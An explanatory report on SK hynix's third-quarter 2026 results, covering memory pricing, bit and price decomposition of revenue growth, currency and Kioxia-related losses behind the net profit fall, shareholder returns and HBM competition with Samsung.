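# SK hynix's third-quarter 2026 results and its long-term supply agreements

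## What does SK hynix sell, and how have memory chips been priced?

SK hynix is a South Korean maker of memory chips, which store data in phones, computers and data centres. On 28 October 2026 it reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won (about $79 billion) for July to September, its first quarter above 100 trillion. It also disclosed that long-term agreements with 14 customers cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028, as Nam reported in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026). Commitments this long are new to the memory industry, which has mostly set prices a quarter at a time and has swung between very large profits and heavy losses.

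### The products and their buyers

DRAM, short for dynamic random-access memory, is a computer's fast working memory. It holds the data the processor is using and loses it when the power goes off. NAND flash keeps data without power. It is slower than DRAM but much cheaper per bit, so device makers use it for storage, such as for photographs in a phone or in a laptop's solid-state drive. DRAM is SK hynix's main business, with 77.3% of sales in the first quarter of 2026 against 22.0% for NAND, according to SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its US share listing.

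Most DRAM is a standard product. Server makers and cloud providers (companies that rent out computing from very large data centres) buy it as DDR5 modules, and phone makers buy a low-power version called LPDDR. Industry standards specify how these parts connect and behave, so a buyer can usually replace a Samsung module with one from SK hynix. This is why price has mattered so much in the memory business. These standard products are usually called conventional DRAM, to distinguish them from high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

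To make HBM, a supplier stacks DRAM chips and connects them with electrodes that run vertically through the silicon. The stack sits right beside an AI processor, which can read data from it far faster than from ordinary memory modules. Nvidia and a few other designers of AI processors buy nearly all HBM. They test each new version at length before accepting it, so switching suppliers is much harder than with DDR5. Two generations are on sale in 2026, HBM3E and the newer HBM4.

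HBM made SK hynix's recent reputation. In October 2025, it accounted for only about 20% of the company's DRAM shipments but more than half of its operating profit, according to an estimate in Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). Across the industry, HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but its share of DRAM revenue shrank because DDR revenue rose by 500%. Those figures come from the research firm Counterpoint, as reported in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

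In NAND, the valuable product is the enterprise SSD, a data-centre storage drive bought mainly by cloud providers. SK hynix gained much of its position in this market by buying Intel's NAND business. It agreed to the deal in 2020, paid $8.8 billion in two instalments, and now runs the business as a subsidiary called Solidigm.

Samsung, SK hynix and the American company Micron dominate the DRAM market. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 37.8% of worldwide DRAM revenue, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). A year earlier, SK hynix was first with 33.2%, just ahead of Samsung's 32.6%, according to TrendForce (2025). China's CXMT is fourth. Counterpoint put its share at 9%, up from 5% a year before, according to 박's *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (2026)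 on the Korean news site iNews24.

NAND has more sellers. Samsung took 28% of NAND revenue in the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix 19% and Japan's Kioxia 15%, with Micron, China's YMTC and the American firm Sandisk behind them (Choi, 2026, *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*).

The leader in HBM is less clear. The research firm IDC gave SK hynix 56.4% of HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026. By October, the investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung had overtaken it during the third quarter, according to 권 and 박's account of the earnings call, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (2026). Counterpoint expects Samsung to be the largest supplier in 2027.

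### Bits and prices

Memory makers count what they sell in bits. Chips differ so much in capacity that a count of chips would mean little, and each new manufacturing process packs more bits onto the same wafer of silicon. The volume sold in a period is the company's bit shipments. Revenue divided by bit shipments gives the average selling price, or ASP. It follows that

revenue = bit shipments × ASP

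and that growth rates multiply:

1 + revenue growth = (1 + bit growth) × (1 + ASP growth)

The worldwide NAND market in the third quarter of 2026 makes a clean example. Suppliers shipped 6% more bits than in the quarter before, at an ASP about 16% higher, and 1.06 × 1.16 is 1.23. Revenue did rise by about 23%, as Choi reported. (Adding 6 and 16 gives only 22. The missing point is the higher price earned on the extra bits.)

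Counterpoint puts the average DRAM price in the same quarter at $1.90 per gigabit. At that price, the 16 gigabytes (128 gigabits) in an ordinary laptop would cost about $243. No laptop maker pays exactly this, because the average includes both cheap phone memory and expensive HBM.

That mixing is the main reason an ASP can mislead. Suppose a company sells 90 units of bits at $1 and 10 at $5. Its ASP is $1.40. If it instead sells 80 units at $1 and 20 at $5, the ASP rises 29% to $1.80, though neither price has changed. Product mix also explains why YMTC, which sells little to servers, could ship 16% of the world's NAND bits but collect only 13% of the revenue. SK hynix reports changes in ASP in dollars, the currency of most of its sales, but reports revenue in won, so a stronger won lowers reported revenue even if bits shipped and dollar prices don't change.

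### How suppliers sold memory before 2026

Large buyers, such as PC makers and cloud providers, have traditionally paid a contract price that they renegotiate with each supplier, typically once a quarter. Each price covers only the next few months' deliveries. As late as July 2026, SK hynix told prospective shareholders that it and its customers typically agree on quantities and prices "at the time of purchase", and that key customers may cut, delay or cancel their orders.

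Prices set this way can rise fast. TrendForce forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise by 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025 and by a further 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026. A buyer who faced both increases would have paid nearly three times as much after six months. SK hynix's DRAM ASP rose less than this because it includes HBM, but it still roughly doubled over the same two quarters, rising by about a quarter and then by about two thirds.

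Memory chips are also sold on a spot market, where traders, makers of memory modules and smaller electronics firms deal in small lots for immediate delivery. This market covers far less volume than contract sales, but its prices can change daily and tend to react first to a shortage or a surplus. Both sides cite spot prices in the next contract negotiation. When spot prices are higher than contract prices, the supplier can easily argue for an increase. Large buyers also use the spot market when they run short. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* describes long-term agreements as a way for such buyers to depend on it less.

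HBM prices have changed less often than conventional DRAM prices because suppliers and customers negotiate them a year at a time. On the October 2026 call, SK hynix said it had already settled HBM volumes and prices for 2027. Annual negotiation makes overall DRAM prices swing less. When TrendForce expected conventional DRAM prices to rise 90–95% in one quarter, it forecast a rise of 80–85% for conventional DRAM and HBM combined.

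Long-term agreements before 2026 bound customers only loosely. They usually set out an intended volume and left the price to later talks. A customer that needed less could order less, and suppliers were reluctant to sue a company whose orders they would want again the next year. According to 박 (2026), in *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법*, three-year agreements were still the norm in 2025, but Samsung, SK hynix and Micron all now sign for about five years. The new agreements also include deposits and limits on how far prices can move.

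### Why the industry booms and busts

When demand for memory jumps, supply takes a long time to catch up. Existing plants already run day and night, so the chips go to the buyers willing to pay more. Buyers who fear running short may then order more than they need, which makes the shortage look worse than it is. SK hynix warns investors of this risk and says real demand may be lower than current orders.

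When prices are high, every supplier earns a lot of cash and spends it on capacity. Each has a reason to build even if it suspects its rivals are building too, because a company that holds back while the others expand loses market share. The new supply comes both from new plants and from better processes in old ones, which yield more bits per wafer.

New memory plants take years to reach full output. SK hynix's M15X plant in the Korean city of Cheongju took two years to build. The company opened its cleanroom, the dust-free production hall, in October 2025. It started the first wafers there in early 2026 and expects to reach full capacity at the end of the year. That would be about three years from the start of construction to full output, even though the company was rushing the project. A supplier that orders a plant at the top of a boom therefore cannot know what the market will be like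 when the plant reaches full capacity.

According to 박, the plants in past cycles opened two or three years after the rush to expand, when demand had already weakened. Customers with full warehouses used up their stocks instead of buying, so orders fell even further than consumption, and prices fell too.

When there is a surplus, memory makers cut output only in a severe slump, because most of their costs remain when a production line stops. They have already paid for the buildings and machines, and they cannot stop research without falling behind on the next generation of chips. As long as a chip sells for more than the materials and power used to make it, an idle machine loses more money than a running one. So the surplus lasts, and the price can fall below the full cost of production. Eventually suppliers cut investment sharply, capacity stops growing, demand catches up, and the next shortage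 begins.

SK hynix has gone from boom to slump twice in the past decade. In 2018, at the top of a boom driven largely by data centres and smartphones, it made an operating profit of about 20.8 trillion won on revenue of about 40.4 trillion won. In 2019, revenue fell by a third to about 27 trillion won, and operating profit fell by 87% to about 2.7 trillion won.

The slump of 2023 was worse. Demand had been strong through 2021 and the first half of 2022, helped by the pandemic, but prices began falling in the third quarter of 2022. In the first quarter of 2023 SK hynix sold around 20% fewer DRAM bits than in the previous quarter, and its average selling price fell by a high-teens percentage, so its DRAM revenue in dollars fell by about a third. Over the whole year the company had revenue of 32.8 trillion won and cost of sales of 33.3 trillion, so it was losing money even before research and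 administration. Those added 7.2 trillion in expenses, bringing the operating loss to 7.7 trillion. The net loss was 9.1 trillion.

The 2024 recovery shows that SK hynix's costs are largely fixed. Revenue doubled that year to 66.2 trillion won, while the cost of sales rose by only 3.2%, so 32.4 trillion of the 33.4 trillion won in additional revenue became gross profit. Fixed costs are why a memory maker's profit rises and falls much more than its sales, and they had the opposite effect on profit in 2019 and 2023, when revenue fell. As profit recovered, SK hynix increased its spending on plant and equipment from 8.3 trillion won in 2023 to 15.9 trillion in 2024 and 27.5 trillion in 2025.

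DRAM and NAND prices do not always move together. In the first quarter of 2025, DRAM prices were flat, but SK hynix's average selling price for NAND fell by around 20% and its NAND shipments fell by almost as much. NAND prices fell again in the second quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, the company's average NAND price rose about 75% from the previous quarter, while it shipped about 10% fewer bits.

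## What did SK hynix report for the third quarter of 2026?

SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won between July and September 2026, four times what it made in all of 2018, the peak of the earlier boom. Revenue and operating profit both set records for the sixth quarter in a row, according to Xinhua's *SK hynix smashes records in Q3 revenue, profit amid global AI boom* (2026). But net profit fell 58% from the second quarter because the company lost heavily on foreign exchange and its investments.

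The table compares the results SK hynix (2026) released on 28 October with those of two earlier quarters and with the brokerages' consensus forecast reported by Nam. The 2025 figures come from DIGITIMES's *SK hynix Announces 3Q25 Financial Results*.

| Trillion won | Q3 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2025 | Consensus for Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 104.6155 | 79.3187 | 24.4489 | 98.23 |
| Operating profit | 83.3338 | 60.5426 | 11.3834 | 76.96 |
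| Operating margin | 80% | 76% | 47% | 78% |
| Net profit | 39.7756 | 93.9226 | 12.5975 | – |

### From revenue to operating profit

Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of making and selling the chips and running the company, including research. In the third quarter these costs came to 21.3 trillion won. They grew by only 2.5 trillion from the second quarter, while revenue grew by 25.3 trillion, so about 90% of the additional revenue became operating profit. This is to be expected when most of the growth comes from higher prices, since a chip costs no more to make when its price goes up. Compared with a year earlier, revenue rose 328%, costs 63% and operating profit 632%.

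The costs include 4.3 trillion won of depreciation and amortisation, which spreads the price of plants and other long-lived assets over the years they are used. Investors often add this charge back to estimate what the business earns before paying for new plants, interest and tax. The result, known as EBITDA, was 87.7 trillion won, or 84% of revenue.

Analysts had expected a record quarter, but revenue and operating profit each beat the consensus by 6.4 trillion won. The forecasts implied costs of about 21.3 trillion won, almost exactly what SK hynix spent, so the extra profit came from higher revenue than analysts expected. The second-quarter results, reported in July, had fallen short of the consensus by 3.3 trillion won in revenue and 2.6 trillion won in operating profit, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 2분기 영업이익 60.5조원 사상 최대…컨센은 하회*.

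All the third-quarter figures are preliminary. On the earnings call, the head of investor relations, Park Seong-hwan, warned that the outside auditors had not finished their review and that the numbers could change, according to the transcript in 董 (2026), *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. Later results from SK hynix's parent company, SK Square, allow a rough check on net profit. SK Square owns about a fifth of SK hynix and counts that share of the chipmaker's net profit in its own operating profit. On 16 November it reported an operating profit of 7.94 trillion won for the quarter, according to Edaily's *SK스퀘어, 3Q 영업익 7.9조 ‘사상 최대’...하이닉스 지분법 이익 반* (2026). A fifth of SK hynix's preliminary net profit of 39.8 trillion won is 7.96 trillion, so any revision to net profit by then was probably small. Revenue and the individual losses can't be confirmed this way.

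### Why net profit fell while operating profit rose

Net profit is operating profit plus gains and minus losses that don't come from selling chips, minus tax. Chief financial officer Kim Woo-hyun gave the main amounts on the call. The "other items" and tax lines below are calculated by subtraction from his totals.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Trillion won |
|---|---|
| Operating profit | 83.3 |
| Net currency losses | −11.6 |
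| Valuation losses on investments | −22.9 |
| Other items, net | +1.9 |
| Pre-tax profit | 50.7 |
| Tax | −10.9 |
| Net profit | 39.8 |

Kim attributed the currency losses to a fall in the exchange rate, meaning that a dollar bought fewer won. SK hynix sells mostly in dollars, so at any time it is likely to hold dollar cash and to have customers who owe it dollars. When the won strengthens, these are worth less in the company's accounts, even if every customer pays in full. The won had strengthened considerably. SK hynix's July share prospectus used a rate of 1,523.5 won to the dollar, whereas Xinhua's conversion of the operating profit in late October implies about 1,335. (The 11.6 trillion is separate from the stronger won's effect on revenue and operating profit.)

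The valuation losses arose because assets that SK hynix owns fell in market value. Accounting rules require companies to restate the value of some kinds of investment every quarter and to count any change as profit or loss. No money enters or leaves the company when it records such a gain or loss.

The same rules had produced a very large gain in the second quarter, when SK hynix reported a net profit of 93.9 trillion won on revenue of 79.3 trillion, a net margin of 118%. Profit can exceed revenue because investment gains count towards profit but not towards revenue. SEC-API.io's *SK hynix: Revenue More Than Triples* (2026), a summary of the company's US filings, puts the second quarter's valuation gain at $34.9 billion, or about 53 trillion won at the prospectus rate. Ansari and Kyal of S&P Global also noted in *SK Hynix postQ* (2026) that non-operating items helped net income beat forecasts,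 although revenue missed them.

The 58% fall in net profit has two causes of about equal size. Without the third-quarter currency and valuation losses, and at the same tax rate of about 21.5%, SK hynix's net profit would have been about 67 trillion won. That is 27 trillion more than it reported, but still 27 trillion less than in the second quarter, even though operating profit rose by almost 23 trillion.

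Much of the swing probably came from Kioxia, SK hynix's Japanese rival in NAND. SK hynix invested about 4 trillion won in Kioxia in 2018 through special-purpose companies set up only to hold the investment. In the first half of 2026 it made a cash gain of around 20 trillion won, mainly by selling its stake in one of these companies, according to 이 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인]SK하이닉스, 100조원 규모 주주 환원…키옥시아 매각 자금 활용*. It kept a convertible bond in another of these companies, tied to about 14% of Kioxia's shares. Because the bond can be exchanged for shares, its value rises and falls with the share price.

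Kim gave a single figure for all investment assets, so it is uncertain how much of the 22.9 trillion won loss came from Kioxia. The size of the holdings suggests that a large part did. SK hynix's long-term investments grew from $9.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $56.0 billion (about 85 trillion won) at the end of June, and the rise in Kioxia's value is the obvious explanation. If the whole loss fell on these investments, they lost about 27% of their June value in three months.

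On 20 November, Edaily's *SK하이닉스, 키옥시아 간접 최대주주 등극…투자법인 CB 주식 전환(종합)* (2026) reported that SK hynix would convert its bond into ordinary shares of the investment company that is Kioxia's largest shareholder. It would also buy out the remaining stake of Bain Capital, an American private-equity firm, and so indirectly become Kioxia's largest shareholder.

Some news reports, including one from the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026), wrongly called the third quarter's net profit a record. InfoQuest also gave the annual rise in operating profit as 557%, which was the second quarter's figure. Third-quarter net profit was less than half that of the second quarter and no higher than in the first, when SK hynix had half as much revenue. Net profit for the first nine months was 173.7 trillion won, according to 杨 (2026), in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*. That leaves about 40 trillion for the first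 quarter.

Operating profit is the better measure of the memory business because the chip market doesn't determine the exchange rate and affects Kioxia's share price only indirectly. But shareholders also own the company's investments, and the Kioxia gains have already funded part of their dividend.

### Cash and payments to shareholders

SK hynix held 114.5 trillion won in cash and cash equivalents at the end of September, up 26.5 trillion from the end of June. The second-quarter figures in StorageNewsletter (2026) imply that it held about 54 trillion at the end of March. It reduced its debt by 2.8 trillion won over the third quarter, to 15.8 trillion. Its net cash (cash minus debt) was therefore 98.7 trillion, up from 69.4 trillion at the end of June.

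The company will need some of this money for new plants. By the end of June it had signed contracts for $40.4 billion (about 62 trillion won) of future capital spending, up from $4.4 billion six months earlier, according to SEC-API.io.

SK hynix also plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026. It would pay at least 30 trillion won in cash dividends and spend more than 60 trillion won buying back and cancelling its own shares, which would leave each remaining share representing a larger part of the company. The plan would fulfil SK hynix's promise to return at least half of its free cash flow, the cash left after it has paid for its operations and investments.

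The third-quarter dividend of 14 trillion won, at 20,000 won a share, implies about 700 million shares. At the late-July price of 1.446 million won, those shares were worth roughly 1,000 trillion won, about ten times the planned return.

The 100 trillion won includes 40 trillion won that had already reached shareholders through a recently completed buyback programme when the company announced the plan. On 28 October the board approved another 20 trillion won of purchases. SK hynix will cancel half of these shares and use the rest to pay staff, and it does not count the shares for staff towards the 100 trillion, as 박 (2026) explained in *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'*. The completed programme and the new cancellation total 50 trillion won, so the target of more than 60 trillion must include other buybacks or cancellations.

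Half of the third-quarter dividend, 10,000 won a share or about 7 trillion won in all, is a special payment from the Kioxia gains. SK hynix will pay the rest of the special dividend with its year-end dividend, once it knows its final Kioxia gains for 2026. 이 wrote that the market had expected the company to distribute about 16 trillion won of these gains. Shareholders cannot count on a similar payment every year, because SK hynix can sell a stake only once.

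### The halted listing of Solidigm

The chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, opened the call himself to explain a decision about Solidigm, the former Intel NAND business. Solidigm had been looking for money to expand production and had considered selling shares, first to private investors and then in an initial public offering (IPO). On 23 October, five days before the results, the company announced that it was no longer considering either.

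Kwak said outside capital could have reduced the amount SK hynix had to invest itself and left it more money to return to shareholders. But financial markets had become volatile, chip stocks had fallen, and Solidigm had concluded that an IPO would not bring the full benefits it expected.

SK hynix's shareholders feared that a separate listing of Solidigm would dilute the value of their shares, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 곽노정 "최대 실적보다 중요한 건 사업 구조 변화"[종합]*. If Solidigm sold new shares to outsiders, SK hynix would own a smaller part of it, and investors interested in its data-centre storage drives could buy Solidigm shares instead of SK hynix's. Dropping the listing removes that worry, but Solidigm still needs the money. Kwak said only that Solidigm's investment and financing would proceed in ways that raise the value of both companies. If outside investors don't provide the capital, more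 of it will probably have to come from SK hynix or from lenders.

### The market's reaction

SK hynix's shares closed 10.89% higher in Seoul on the day of the results. Some of the gain may have been part of a wider recovery, since the KOSPI, South Korea's main share index, rose by more than 6%. But SK hynix is one of the largest companies in the index, so part of the KOSPI's rise came from SK hynix's own gain.

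Three months earlier, SK hynix reported record results but missed the consensus forecast. Its shares fell 6.7% on 29 July, and its US-listed shares fell 6.3%. Samsung reported a record profit the next day, but both companies' shares fell sharply that week (Fortune, 2026). Investors were worried about how much the two companies planned to spend on new capacity and about growing competition from China. Those worries are about later years, so one good quarter cannot resolve them.

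SK hynix beat the forecasts in October, and on the same morning it gave investors two other reasons to buy. It announced the 100 trillion won return and said that long-term agreements covered more than half of its capacity for the next two years. We cannot tell from the share price alone how much each piece of news affected it. Management said on the call that the shares were still undervalued given the company's profits and cash flow.

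## Did prices, volumes or new products drive the quarter?

Higher prices drove most of the quarter's growth. SK hynix shipped about 10% more DRAM bits in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and slightly fewer NAND bits. Its average selling price (ASP) rose by a high-twenties percentage for DRAM and by around 25% for NAND, according to Kim Woo-hyun in 董's transcript of the earnings call. Some of the rise in ASP came from selling more of the expensive products, mainly server memory and data-centre drives. HBM4, the newest product, probably added little revenue.

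### Splitting the growth into price and volume

If "high twenties" means 28%, DRAM revenue in dollars rose by 41% (1.10 × 1.28 = 1.41), well above the 32% growth in total revenue. NAND accounts for part of the difference. If NAND shipments fell by 2% and the ASP rose by 25%, NAND revenue grew by only 22.5%.

In the second quarter, DRAM brought in 58.3 trillion won and NAND 21 trillion, according to Ansari and Kyal. Growth of 41% in DRAM and 22.5% in NAND would have raised these to 82.1 trillion and 25.7 trillion, or 107.8 trillion together. SK hynix reported 104.6 trillion, which is 3.2 trillion less than this estimate.

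| Trillion won (estimates) | DRAM | NAND | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-quarter revenue | 58.3 | 21.0 | 79.3 |
| Change in bits shipped | +5.8 | −0.4 | +5.4 |
| Higher ASP | +18.0 | +5.1 | +23.1 |
| Stronger won and rounding | – | – | −3.2 |
| Third-quarter revenue | – | – | 104.6 |

Before the last adjustment, the higher ASP accounts for about four fifths of the growth. (The ASP line includes the higher price earned on the additional bits.)

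The stronger won is the most likely explanation for the missing 3.2 trillion, since the ASP changes are in dollars and revenue is in won. Two sets of brokerage figures support the dollar reading. SK증권's *SK 하이닉스 2Q26 Conference call* (2026), a note from the Korean brokerage SK Securities, lists DRAM ASP changes of 2%, 6% and 24% for the last three quarters of 2025. A separate SK증권 model has the ASP in dollars per gigabit rising from 0.50 to 0.51, 0.54 and 0.67 over the same period, which works out to the same percentages. The match shows only that the brokerage reads the company's figures as dollar figures, because it may have calculated one series from the other.

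The second quarter is a better check. The dollar was strong then, so a calculation in dollar prices should come out too low instead of too high. Applying the brokerage's second-quarter changes in bits and ASP to first-quarter revenue gives about 77.8 trillion won. SK hynix reported 79.3 trillion, about 2% more. Samsung also benefited, saying the strong dollar added about 3.1 trillion won to its second-quarter operating profit (권, 2026, *1500원대→1370원…삼성·SK 실적에 '환율 역풍'*).

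The dollar then fell to 1,370 won by 24 September, 12% below its three-month high of 1,559. The effect on revenue was smaller than 12% because SK hynix sells chips throughout the quarter, so its revenue depends on the average rate. That average would have to be about 3% lower than in the second quarter to explain the whole gap. A steady fall from 1,559 to 1,370 would give an average of about 1,465, which is 3% below 1,510, roughly the rate in the company's July prospectus. The exchange rate could therefore explain the gap, though these figures are not actual quarterly averages.

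Because the growth figures are rounded, the gap could be anywhere from 1.3 trillion to 5.1 trillion won. This range assumes that DRAM bits grew by 9% to 11%, that DRAM ASP rose by 27% to 29%, and that the NAND figures could also be off by a percentage point either way. Price is by far the largest contributor at both ends of the range.

Price accounts for even more of the growth over a full year. Chaining the brokerage's quarterly figures with Kim's for the third quarter gives a DRAM ASP about 3.4 times as high as a year earlier, on only 21% more bits, and a NAND ASP about 4.5 times as high, on 10% more bits. These figures imply that revenue was about 4.1 times as high for DRAM and 4.9 times as high for NAND. The company's total revenue was 4.3 times as high, which is consistent with these estimates.

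Price increases have been getting smaller. The average selling price of DRAM rose 64% in the first quarter of 2026, 29% in the second and about 28% in the third. NAND price increases slowed more sharply, from 74% to 54% and then about 25%.

### Why a price rise is nearly all profit

About 90% of the revenue SK hynix added between the second and third quarters became operating profit. This incremental margin was the same over a full year, as operating profit rose by 72.0 trillion won from the third quarter of 2025 on 80.2 trillion won of additional revenue.

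Suppose a batch of chips sells for 100 won and costs 24 won to make and sell, roughly SK hynix's position in the second quarter. If the price rises by 25%, the company receives 125 won for the same chips and its costs stay the same. Profit rises from 76 to 101 won and the margin from 76% to 81%. If the company instead sells 25% more chips at the old price, and its costs grow in proportion, it also receives 125 won but spends 30. Profit rises only to 95 won, and the margin stays at 76%.

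The high incremental margin and the ASP figures both point to higher prices. The margin alone would not prove a price rise, because many of a memory maker's costs are fixed, so it can also turn most of its new revenue into profit by filling idle machines. But SK hynix's costs rose 13% from the second quarter, somewhat faster than DRAM shipments and much faster than NAND shipments. One likely reason is that the company is moving towards products that cost more to make.

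The stronger won reduced costs as well as revenue, because chipmakers buy many materials abroad. It also makes imported machines cheaper, but that saving comes in later years through lower depreciation, as 권 explained.

The year-on-year figure also reflects a turnaround in NAND. SK Securities estimated that SK hynix's NAND business made a small operating loss of 31 billion won in the third quarter of 2025. Its average selling price is now more than four times as high, and it has only a tenth more bits to produce, so the business must now be very profitable.

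### What SK hynix sold more of

SK hynix's average selling prices rose by more than market prices alone would explain, which suggests that higher-priced products made up more of its sales. TrendForce had forecast that third-quarter contract prices would rise 13–18% for conventional DRAM and 10–15% for NAND, according to *삼성·SK하이닉스, 3분기 190조 육박...또 사상 최대* (권, 2026). SK hynix's increases were roughly ten percentage points above the top of each range.

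That comparison is imperfect because actual prices may have beaten the forecast. A better benchmark for NAND is the worldwide ASP, which Choi reported had risen about 16%. SK hynix's ASP rose about 25%, a gain of about 8% relative to the worldwide average (1.25 ÷ 1.16 = 1.08). Product mix probably explains much of the difference, though the company may also have negotiated larger increases than its rivals.

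SK hynix gave up NAND volume for a better product mix. In July it forecast that NAND shipments would grow by a low single-digit percentage, but they fell slightly, which Kim attributed to a change in sales strategy. The company concentrated on enterprise SSDs made with its 321-layer NAND, which stacks memory cells in 321 layers on one chip. These drives use triple-level cells (TLC), which store three bits each.

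The main change in DRAM was in server DDR5, whose shipments rose more than 40% from the second quarter, while total DRAM shipments rose only 10%. If shipments of every other product had stayed flat, server DDR5 would have made up about a quarter of second-quarter shipments. If its share was larger, SK hynix must have shipped fewer bits of something else, most likely memory for phones and PCs.

Such a shift would reverse what happened in the second quarter. The bank UBS blamed that quarter's weaker-than-expected average selling price for DRAM on a larger share of mobile products, some fixed-price contracts and late HBM4 shipments, according to 권 (2026), in *UBS "삼성전자, 내년 SK하이닉스 제치고 HBM 1위 전망*.

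HBM4 entered full production and began shipping in volume in the third quarter. It sells for more than HBM3E, and Kim named it as one reason for the higher DRAM ASP. Korean coverage gave it more weight. In *SK하이닉스, 새역사… 분기 매출 104조 돌파*, 이 (2026) put HBM first among the data-centre products behind the record revenue.

The available estimates don't support that ranking. HBM revenue was 9.4 trillion won in the second quarter, only 12% of the company's total. Bernstein estimated that it grew 11% in dollar terms in the third quarter, to $7.6 billion. HBM would then account for about 1 trillion won of the company's roughly 28.5 trillion won revenue increase before the currency effect, and conventional DRAM revenue would have risen by nearly half. Even if Bernstein's estimate is well off, HBM would still be a small part of the growth.

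The delay to HBM4 may have helped server sales. TrendForce reported in June that SK hynix had trouble aligning HBM4's data signals, which delayed customer approval. As a result, the company moved some capacity to DDR5 and LPDDR5, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. At mid-2026 prices, it gave up little by doing so.

### Why conventional DRAM has been more profitable than HBM

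A year earlier, HBM was much more profitable than conventional DRAM. In April, SK Securities estimated that HBM's profit margin in the first quarter of 2026 was 30 to 40 percentage points lower than conventional DRAM's, and it expected the gap to widen in the second quarter.

Suppliers agreed 2026 HBM prices in annual negotiations, mostly before conventional DRAM prices rose sharply. TrendForce puts the average HBM price for 2026 at $1.74 per gigabit. SK hynix's average price for all its DRAM was $0.67 at the end of 2025, but the three increases since then would take it to about $1.81. By this estimate, HBM sells for slightly less per bit than the company's DRAM as a whole, even though it takes extra manufacturing steps.

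This gives suppliers a strong argument in price talks. HBM and conventional DRAM compete for the same production capacity, so making more HBM leaves SK hynix with less capacity for server memory. If server memory earns more, HBM customers have to offer a better price or risk getting less HBM. SK Securities argued in April that HBM prices would have to rise for this reason, for existing products as well as new generations.

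Kim said the HBM terms SK hynix had settled for 2027 reflected HBM4's greater value, and he expected the profitability gap to narrow meaningfully (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*). Management also expected 2027 HBM profitability to be far above the peaks of past cycles.

TrendForce expects the average HBM price to more than double in 2027, to $3.84 per gigabit, 권 (2026) reported in *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도* three weeks before the results. It forecasts prices of $2.30–2.50 for HBM3E, $3–5 for HBM4 and more than $5 for HBM4's successor, HBM4E.

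If HBM earns a 45% margin at $1.74 per gigabit, each gigabit costs about 96 cents to make and sell. At $3.84, the same cost would leave a 75% margin. The real improvement would be smaller because HBM4 is more complicated to produce. SK hynix made the base die (the chip at the bottom of the stack that handles signals) for HBM3E in its own plants, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the one for HBM4 using an advanced process.

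SK hynix may also get lower prices than the market average. Son In-jun, an analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities, estimated that Samsung was negotiating HBM4 prices from about $4 to the high $4 range. SK hynix had reportedly started lower with some customers and renegotiated part of its volume up to the low $3 range. The talks were still under way, and neither company had confirmed the figures.

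### Has Samsung overtaken SK hynix in HBM?

Bernstein estimated that Samsung's HBM revenue rose 33% in the third quarter to $8.7 billion, ahead of SK hynix's $7.6 billion. That would be the first time Samsung has led in the current HBM boom.

The bank based this estimate on South Korea's regional HBM export statistics. It attributed exports from South Chungcheong province, where Samsung packages its HBM, to Samsung, and those from North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi, where SK hynix has its plants, to SK hynix. Exports from the SK hynix regions almost doubled between August and September, so the estimate is sensitive to shipments in the last weeks of the quarter. A chip can also leave the country in one quarter and count as revenue in another.

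Bernstein also noted that Samsung's HBM exports in September were worth about four times as much per kilogram as SK hynix's, and took this as a sign that Samsung's HBM4 had become more competitive. Weight is a poor measure of how much memory a shipment contains, so the gap doesn't mean that Samsung charges four times as much.

The ranking depends heavily on which second-quarter estimate is used. Bernstein's growth rates imply second-quarter HBM revenue of about $6.5 billion for Samsung and $6.8 billion for SK hynix. Counterpoint's estimates show a much wider gap, with SK hynix at 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18% (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*). Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's shares would still leave SK hynix ahead by about 25%.

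Samsung is catching up quickly. Its share of HBM was only 21% in the first quarter. In February it began commercial shipments of HBM4, made with a newer DRAM process (1c) than its rivals used for their first HBM4. In July it forecast that its HBM4 sales would more than triple in the third quarter and that its share of HBM would rise to roughly match its share of all DRAM (Chen, 2026, *Samsung sees tripled HBM4 sales in 3Q26*).

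SK hynix responded on the October call that its HBM4 yield, the proportion of chips that work, had exceeded its plan and that it had raised its target. It said HBM3E yield was also above the level planned for a mature product. Management described its yields in both chip production and later assembly as among the best in the industry, according to 권 and 박.

Yield matters especially for HBM because one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each step in stacking 12 chips succeeds 99% of the time, 89% of the stacks will work, but that falls to 78% if each step succeeds 98% of the time. *메모리 반도체 3사, 'HBM4 수율' 경쟁 점화…하반기 수익 판가름* (권, 2026) reported that by July all three large suppliers were trying to raise HBM4 yields, when conventional DRAM prices had begun to rise more slowly and HBM margins mattered more.

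But good yields are consistent with Bernstein's estimate, because a company can make HBM4 efficiently and still sell less of it than a rival that started earlier or charges more. SK hynix did not give a yield percentage, so investors cannot compare its yields with Samsung's.

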